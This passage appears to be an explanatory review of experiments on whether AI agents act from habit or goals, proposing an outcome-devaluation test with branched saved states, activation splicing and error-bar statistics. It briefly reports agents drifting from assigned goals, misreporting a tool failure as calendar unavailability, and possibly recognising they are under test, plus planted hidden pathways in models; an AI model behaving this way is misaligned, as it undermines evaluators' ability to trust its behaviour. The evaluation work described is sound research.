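Recording a failed action in a small model's context can even make the model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model acted by writing a call, a line of text that tells a program to use a tool. Gumaan measured how likely the model was to write a particular faulty call, then added the call and its error message to the context and measured again. The probability of the faulty call, among four possible calls, rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

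To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. This splits the change in the call's log-probability into two parts:

total change = effect of having the call in the context + effect of marking it as failed

For the largest model, the total effect was 13.91, of which 11.67 came from the presence of the call and 2.24 from the error message. Across models and tasks, the presence of the call accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message made the call more likely when it should have made it less likely, perhaps because it named the tool again. When the task was to repair a program, error messages discouraged repetition, but far too weakly to offset copying.

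A second record of the same failure made another repetition even more likely. Rats press less as an extinction test goes on, but a model like this could press more, because each unrewarded press would add another example to its context.

An instruction not to repeat failed calls had almost no effect on the probability of repeating them. Replacing the faulty call with a short description of the failure removed about three quarters of the increase in that probability. Deleting the failure was worse than keeping it. One model, which always chose its most probable output, repeated 80% of its failed calls after the deletion, up from 31%. Deletion returned the model to the context that had produced the mistake, so it made the same mistake again. An agent can therefore persist because it copies earlier calls from its record or because the record of what went wrong is missing.

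Within each model family, the larger models copied less. Gumaan fitted a trend to the six models but advises against using it to predict the behavior of much larger ones. This much copying is well established only in models far smaller than those that run most agents.

### Tools that silently stop working

More capable agents also persist, though not always for the same reason. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted a test from psychology in which the correct rule changes without warning. The agents scheduled meetings over 90 turns, with three groups of tools for finding a free time. The groups did the same job under different names, but only one worked at any moment, and the other two returned a bare failure message.

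Group A worked for the first 15 turns, and then group B took over. After turn 40, Ye continued each run from the same saved point in three branches. B kept working in the first, A worked again in the second, and group C, which had never worked before, took over in the third. The branch where B kept working shows how the agent would have behaved without a change. After turn 65, the branches split again.

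The first four rows of the table cover the 25 turns after the first split. The row on fixed routines gives the share of periods after a possible change in which the agent called the same groups on every turn. The accuracy score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each possible change. An agent that sent half its calls there both times would score 0.25.

| | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | GPT-5.5 |
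|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to B when B kept working | 40% | 86% | 70% | 52% |
| Calls to C when C took over | 17% | 40% | 23% | 25% |
| Turns without a call to C after C took over | 39% | 34% | 57% | 13% |
| Tasks completed after C took over | 60% | 66% | 39% | 87% |
| Periods with a fixed routine | 66% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Accuracy | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy with an instruction to switch after failure | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.86 |

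This test changes what an action yields while the outcome keeps its worth. A free meeting time was as useful as before, but the agents now needed different tools to find it. The equivalent in the lever example would be for the left lever to break while red tokens kept their value. The agents also discovered the change by using the tools, with no separate exposure phase, so even an agent that relied only on cached values should have adapted.

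GPT-5.5 sent only a quarter of its calls to C, the new group, but completed 87% of its tasks. It usually called C along with one or both of the other groups. This may be a reasonable hedge when tools can stop working without notice, since an extra call is a much smaller problem than a failed task. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in fewer runs, did much the same and completed 99% of its tasks after the change to C.

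Another of Ye's experiments supports this reading. In a cloud-storage version with five groups of tools, GPT-5.5 called all five on every turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but only about one when the descriptions presented them as rival providers. Its use of several groups therefore depended on how it understood their purpose, which would be surprising if it were only copying. With two levers, a hedging agent might occasionally press left to check whether red tokens had regained their value, and a tester who counted those presses might mistake them for a weak habit.

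DeepSeek looks more like an animal with a habit. In 12 of its 16 runs, it had settled on B before the change to C. Whenever it left out C in these runs, it went back to B. In some other runs, it chose A from the start and kept choosing it through both changes. In one of these, its only reasoning after the second change was "All failed", and it then picked a meeting time from the output of a tool for comparing time zones. Copying could produce this routine, but Ye didn't test that by editing the record.

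MiMo had settled on B in only 2 of 16 runs, so in most runs it had no routine to abandon. In one run, the user had asked for a morning meeting, and when the tools returned "false", MiMo mistakenly concluded that nobody was free in the morning. It tried several more tools from the old groups, then drafted an email suggesting other days. It had noticed the failures but attributed them to the calendar instead of the tools. An agent that sees a red token with a zero could make a similar mistake, for example by blaming a temporary fault in the scoring.

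But misunderstanding can't explain everything. Ye reran part of the test with a message that described the failed tool as temporarily unavailable. Accuracy barely changed for GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek, though there were only four or five runs of each.

The instruction in the last row told the agent to keep using whichever tool had just worked and to switch groups as soon as it failed. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could clearly follow this strategy, so their earlier behaviour doesn't reflect a fixed inability to change. But because the instruction gave them the solution, their improved scores don't show that they would have found it themselves. MiMo hardly improved, and Ye suggests that models like it may need different training or some external control.

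### Outcomes that never mattered

An agent's behaviour may also stay the same because the outcome never influenced it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, seven language models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 1,000 people from one country or another. Their choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94% of the rest.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Three other language models compared entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for an outcome the model had ranked highly won 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. On the essay task, letting the models reason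 before they wrote made no difference.

The models were capable of better work. When the researchers urged them to try hard, their entries won 76.8% of comparisons, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Entries with a harmful outcome attached won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had none, so the models took in at least some of what they read about outcomes. But the prospect of an outcome they preferred didn't improve their writing.

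A tester needs evidence that an outcome influences the agent before devaluing it. If one of the preferred outcomes had never improved the agent's writing, making that outcome worthless would leave the quality of the writing unchanged. The tester could mistake this for a habit, when it would be more like the result of testing a rat that had never wanted the food.

The experiment measured effort, whereas a test with two levers measures choice. The same models chose consistently when the options were the outcomes themselves, so they might switch levers correctly even if they wouldn't write a better essay for either token. A preference also may not carry over from one kind of choice to another. Abels and colleagues found that preferences from standard questionnaire-style tasks didn't consistently predict what models did in games about shared resources, while preferences inferred from one game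 were more useful for predicting choices in the others. The best evidence that an agent values red tokens is therefore its behaviour in the lever task itself.

### Attachment to an old goal

The remaining explanation is that the agent has come to value the outcome for itself. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates goal drift in language-model agents that managed a portfolio of shares. In some runs their goal changed, for instance between maximising profits and minimising emissions. When asked about their goal at the end, agents that no longer stated the assigned one almost always described a mixture of the two. This might suggest that they kept some attachment to the other goal, but text about both goals was still in their context, so they may only have been combining what they had read.

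The grid-world experiments in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* make copying a less likely explanation. An agent running on GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in as few moves as possible. For each move, it received the rules and the current grid but no history of earlier moves to imitate. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

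The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few unnecessary moves, but 75% of them were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. If the key had no influence, this figure might be about 50%, although the agent could have favoured that path for some other reason.

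The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that the goal in the prompt didn't fully suppress this association. If so, a language-model agent could favor gold coins or trophies even if collecting them had never earned it anything in the episode. A tester using such objects as outcomes could mistake a preference from earlier training for a habit formed during the test. Plain red and blue tokens are less likely to cause this problem.

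The experiment with the key doesn't show that the agent valued the key for itself. The prompt still included the instructions that keys open doors and that the agent must pick up a key before opening a door, so an agent that hadn't checked the whole grid for a door might collect the key as a precaution.

The agent might also have had an inaccurate picture of the grid. In separate tests without keys, the researchers used a decoder to reconstruct the agent's internal map from its activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be due to chance, because there are only four possible moves and the decoder makes mistakes. Still, in some of the moves where the agent seemed drawn to the wrong object, it could have been trying to reach the goal but mistaken about where things were.

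## How to run a within-episode test that can be interpreted

Copying, hedging and preferences left over from training can all make an agent look habitual, and a fixed rule can make it look as if it uses an outcome model. Lever presses alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the experiment has to include comparisons that do.

The protocol described here is a proposal that combines published methods nobody appears to have run together. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes the closest published design, which is to reward an agent for its responses to cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy at length. The tester then makes the outcome worthless, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by announcing the change, and tests the agent without feedback. In that design the agent learns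 its responses through changes to its weights, whereas here the weights stay frozen throughout, so one saved episode can be the starting point for several comparisons.

### A learning phase that favours neither lever

Each episode starts with two levers and two kinds of token. The tester invents new tokens each time and decides at random which lever gives which, so the agent has to learn the pairing within the episode. Qin and colleagues likewise drew new names for every trial of their puzzles. A meta-RL agent that receives tokens as lists of numbers can get new lists, as the transformer in *From Memories to Maps* did in each test environment. For convenience, red and blue still stand for the two tokens here, with red coming from the left lever.

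Only one lever is present at a time in this phase. Each lever appears 20 times, in shuffled order, and gives its token on 10 of the 20 presses. Each token earns a reward of 1. By the end, the agent has pressed both levers equally often and earned the same from each, so about half of its first choices should be the left lever if neither token is devalued. After equal practice, an agent that copies its earlier presses could favour a lever only because it pressed that lever most recently, so the left lever should be the last one pressed in half of the episodes.

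The tester then saves the complete state of the agent and its environment and continues from that state in four branches, much as Ye did with the meeting-scheduling agents.

| Branch | Reward with red | Reward with blue | Levers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red devalued | 0 | 1 | deliver nothing |
| Blue devalued | 1 | 0 | deliver nothing |
| Omission only | 1 | 1 | deliver nothing |
| No change | 1 | 1 | deliver tokens as before |

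The exposure phase has no levers. In every branch, the agent receives ten red and ten blue tokens in the same shuffled order, and only the rewards differ. Kwon and colleagues used the same kind of control.

The last two branches give the agent identical observations up to its first press, so its first choices in them should differ only by chance. A larger difference would reveal a fault in the experiment, such as a program that lets the agent see whether the levers are working.

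### Checking that the agent registered the change

Before interpreting any lever press, the tester needs to know whether the agent has learned that red is worthless. To check, the tester offers the agent a free token and gives it half a point for declining. An agent that values red at 0 and blue at 1 should decline a free red token and accept a free blue one. Without the half point, even an agent that had learned red was worthless would have no reason to decline a red token.

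Experimenters who work with rats usually run the consumption test after the lever test, as Alcaraz, Fresno and colleagues did in *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* (2018). A rat can take only one test first, and the first test may affect the second.

With a frozen agent, the tester saves the state again at the end of the exposure phase, then offers the free token to one copy and the levers to another, so that neither test can affect the other.

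This check can still mislead. The planner that Garrett and colleagues simulated refused food when no lever was present, but expected the same food to be pleasant at the lever. The tester should therefore repeat the offer in another copy, with both levers in view but locked. An agent that declines red without the levers and accepts it with them has probably concluded that the news doesn't apply where the levers are.

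The tester can also ask another copy of a language-model agent which token each lever gives. Schulz and Scheuber include a test of this knowledge in their design. They predict that an agent will do badly on it if it keeps responding because its goal-directed control is weak, but that its knowledge should be intact if the cause is an overly strong habit. A meta-RL agent can't answer in words, so the tester would need a decoder to read the expected token from its activations.

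A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the agent can act on what it knows. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can take in new information from their context without being able to use it flexibly.

### One choice per copy

In the test, both levers return and the agent presses one. The tester records that press, discards the copy and restores the saved state before the next choice. Each copy makes only one scored choice, so what the agent learns from a missing token cannot affect the results.

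The effect can disappear over a longer test. In *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, devaluation significantly reduced rats' pressing only in the first three minutes of a nine-minute extinction test.

Experimenters can't return a rat to its state before a test, so they wait or retrain it. In *Junk Food Exposure Disrupts Selection of Food-Seeking Actions in Rats*, the second test came 48 hours after the first, with the other food devalued. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, Halbout and colleagues retrained their rats between tests, which can restore lever pressing but can't erase the experience of the first test.

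As Gumaan points out, attempts within a single run aren't independent, because each one has the earlier ones in its context. Letting one copy choose 200 times in a row would be quicker, but it wouldn't give 200 independent choices.

The protocol's controls remove different explanations of the agent's choice:

| Control | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Devalue blue instead of red | The agent prefers one lever whatever the tokens are worth, or any bad news makes it switch |
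| No devaluation | The pause without levers, or receiving free tokens, changed the choice |
| Omission only | Missing tokens alone caused a change in later presses |
| Test with tokens that never lost their worth in training | The agent learned a response to one particular worthless token |
| Swap which lever gives which token | The agent follows a rule that links a worthless colour to a lever's position |
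| Restore the saved state before every choice | Earlier test choices taught the agent something |

The omission-only branch matters only if the tester lets some copies continue past their first press. Those extra presses can show how quickly the agent responds to missing tokens, but they don't count towards the main score.

The tester sets aside some tokens that always keep their worth in training, and devalues only those in the test. Other tokens should become worthless during training, because an agent that has never seen this happen may ignore the change. With a language model, nobody can check all the training text, so invented token names are the nearest substitute for set-aside tokens.

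None of these controls stops an agent from recognising the test. Ye searched the agents' written reasoning for explicit mentions of a benchmark, test or experiment, and found them in none of 35,095 passages from DeepSeek and in 37 of 44,240 from MiMo. An agent can recognise a test without writing that it has, but the search takes little effort and can also find sentences the agent wrote during the exposure phase, such as "avoid the left lever".

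### What a saved state has to contain

If the two copies are identical, only the exposure phase can cause a systematic difference between their first choices. Such a difference shows that what the agent saw in that phase changed its choice, but not how.

A copy is exact only if the saved state holds everything that can affect the next choice. For a recurrent agent, this means its hidden state and the state of the task. A language-model agent requires more, and the snapshots in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) contain the dialogue, the agent's memory and intermediate reasoning, and the side effects of its earlier tool calls. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) replays the earlier days of a run instead of restoring a snapshot, so all continuations share the same history and the same future random draws.

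A notes file is a likely source of leaks between branches. If a copy in the red-devalued branch writes "red is worthless" in a file that every copy reads, copies in the no-change branch may also avoid the left lever, and devaluation will seem to have no effect. The tester therefore has to restore the file to its saved version too.

*SPROUT* (2026), a system for training software agents, prevents this kind of leak by giving each restored branch its own layer of storage on top of the saved files. It also forbids background processes, which are hard to save. The checkpoints in *RippleCP* (2026) leave out running processes and open tool sessions, which would be a problem here if either could affect a lever press. *RippleCP* also ran its matched branches in random order, which would be a useful precaution in this test. If copies in the no-change branch avoid the left lever only when they run after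 a red-devalued copy, the earlier copy is affecting the later one.

### Blocking and splicing

A tester with access to the network's activations can also investigate which observations a choice depends on. With a transformer, one way is to block attention to selected entries in the context, as Fang and Rajan did. Suppose an agent has pressed the right lever three times and received nothing. If blocking attention to those three results makes the agent pick each lever as often as it does on first choices, those results caused the change in its behavior.

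The block on attention to the results of the empty presses must cover every later entry as well as the moment of choice, because those entries may otherwise contain what the network computed from the results. The network then behaves almost like a copy that never received the results, and restoring the saved state is an easier way to get such a copy.

Blocking is more useful for the earlier phases. If the agent still avoids the left lever when it can't attend to the learning phase, it must be getting the pairing from somewhere else, perhaps from its weights or from a conclusion it stored in a later entry. This method doesn't work on a recurrent network, which has no separate entries to block.

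Splicing activations from one episode into another can show what the agent stored when it learned that red was worthless. The two episodes need opposite pairings of lever and token. In the donor episode, the right lever gives red, and red becomes worthless. In the host episode, the left lever gives red, and both tokens keep their value. The tester replaces the host's activations for the exposure phase with the donor's, then lets the agent choose a lever in the host episode.

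If the copied activations mean "red is worthless", the agent should combine this with the host's pairing and press right. If they mean "avoid the right lever", a conclusion the agent reached while reading, it should press left. The splices by Qin and colleagues mostly suggested the first kind of storage, but their puzzles involved no rewards. As a control, the tester can splice between two no-change episodes with the same pairing, which should not change the agent's choice.

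Splicing can also produce the expected choice for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push activations outside their normal range. Suppose a state has two coordinates and normally lies within a distance r of some centre. Combining one coordinate from each of two normal states can produce a state up to √2 × r from the centre, about 41% beyond the limit. Such a state can activate pathways that the network doesn't use in its ordinary choices.

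Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways of this kind in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Many interventions then gave the expected answer through a planted pathway, and measuring how far the altered activations were from normal ones didn't reliably identify these cases. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, successful interventions almost never relied on individual units working outside their normal range, but in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of one method's successes on a grammar task depended on abnormal activity. A splice that moves the agent to the predicted lever is therefore good evidence about what the agent stored, but not proof.

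### How many choices are enough

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for this kind of experiment. If a proportion p of n independent choices go to the left lever, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 200 choices and a baseline of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 200) = 0.069, or about 7 percentage points. An agent with no preference will usually choose left between 43% and 57% of the time. Halving the margin takes four times as many choices, so a tester who wants to detect a shift of 4 or 5 points needs about 800.

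The 200 choices are independent only if each comes from a different learning phase. Restoring one saved state 200 times would give a precise estimate for that history but little information about others, because its most recent press or token names might favour one lever.

Miller works through an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. If an agent's probability of pressing left varies in the same way across N histories, and the tester takes K choices from each, the margin is

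margin = 1.96 × √((1/12 + 1/(6K)) / N)

The margin for 200 choices is again 7 points if each comes from a different history, but 14 points if ten come from each of 20 histories. Even unlimited choices from those 20 histories would leave a margin of nearly 13 points. Ye's error estimates likewise treat each shared history, not each branch, as the independent unit.

Sometimes the tester can read the probability of each choice instead of sampling choices. A meta-RL agent's policy gives these probabilities, and so does an open-weight language model that answers in a single token without reasoning first. Reading them removes the sampling noise, which in the example reduces the margin for 200 histories from 7 points to 4. Miller advises against reducing noise by making a model less random. At the least random setting, a model with a 51% preference for the left lever would choose it every time.

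The tester should subtract the red-devalued branch's result from the blue-devalued branch's within each history, then average the differences. Any preference for the left lever that the history created then tends to cancel out. This also usually gives a smaller margin of error than comparing two separate sets of histories. With 200 histories in each set, the margin for the difference would be about 10 percentage points if both percentages were near 50%.

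The simple formula fails with small samples and extreme results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such margins are usually far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred data points. If an agent never chooses left in 20 tries, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which Ye used for proportions, gives a more believable range of 0% to 16%.

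### Reading the results

The table gives the expected results for three imaginary agents. Each lever delivers its token half the time, and choices follow the softmax rule with β at 5. All three agents have learned what the tokens are worth. The cached-value agent stores a value for each token and each lever, but not which lever gives which token. The cue-rule agent trained only with red on the left and blue on the right, and learned to press right after a worthless red token and left after a worthless blue one.

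| Test | Outcome model | Cue rule | Cached value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lever chosen, nothing devalued | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Left lever chosen, red devalued | 8% | 8% | 50% |
| Left lever chosen, blue devalued | 92% | 92% | 50% |
| Left lever chosen, red devalued, tokens swapped so that left gives blue | 92% | 8% | 50% |
| Left lever chosen, green replaces red and is devalued | 8% | 50% | 50% |
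| Free worthless red token declined | 92% | 92% | 92% |

With 200 independent choices in each cell, chance can't plausibly explain any of the large differences. The agent with the outcome model avoids whichever lever gives the worthless token, even when the tokens trade places or the worthless token is new. An agent with a successor representation would produce the same column, but exchanging the contents of the boxes can help distinguish the two agents.

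The cue rule matches the outcome model in the ordinary branches but fails when the tokens swap levers. This difference is visible only if the tester reports the two arrangements separately. If red is worthless, the cue-rule agent presses the lever with the valued token 92% of the time in the original arrangement and 8% of the time after the swap. The average is 50%, the same as for the agent with cached values. A tester who swapped the tokens only to balance the design and then pooled the results would therefore mistake the cue rule for a habit.

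The cached-value agent declines the free red token but presses both levers equally. Other agents could produce the same two results. An agent that has forgotten which lever gives red would fail the question about the levers, and one that thinks the change in red's value doesn't apply at the levers would accept a free red token when they are in view. If the agent passes both checks and still shows no preference between the levers, it knows the relevant facts but isn't using them to choose.

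Real results will often fall between these columns. Suppose an agent chooses left 35% of the time when red is worthless and 65% when blue is. The 30-point difference is well outside the margin, so the news affects its choices. But we can't tell from the percentages whether the agent doubts the news or gives it little weight.

A tester working with a language model might also check whether the result was predictable from the text alone. Schulz and Scheuber suggest showing the same text to models from other developers and asking them to predict the outcome. If they predict it correctly, the experiment can't distinguish an agent that shares a human psychological process from one that continues the text based on its training. Among the 43 studies they audited, none that used a model trained on text had ruled out this second explanation with a test. A correct prediction would undermine a claim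 that the agent has human-like habits, but not the narrower conclusion that it combined the pairing with the token's new worth, because a model predicting the agent's choice would have to combine them too.
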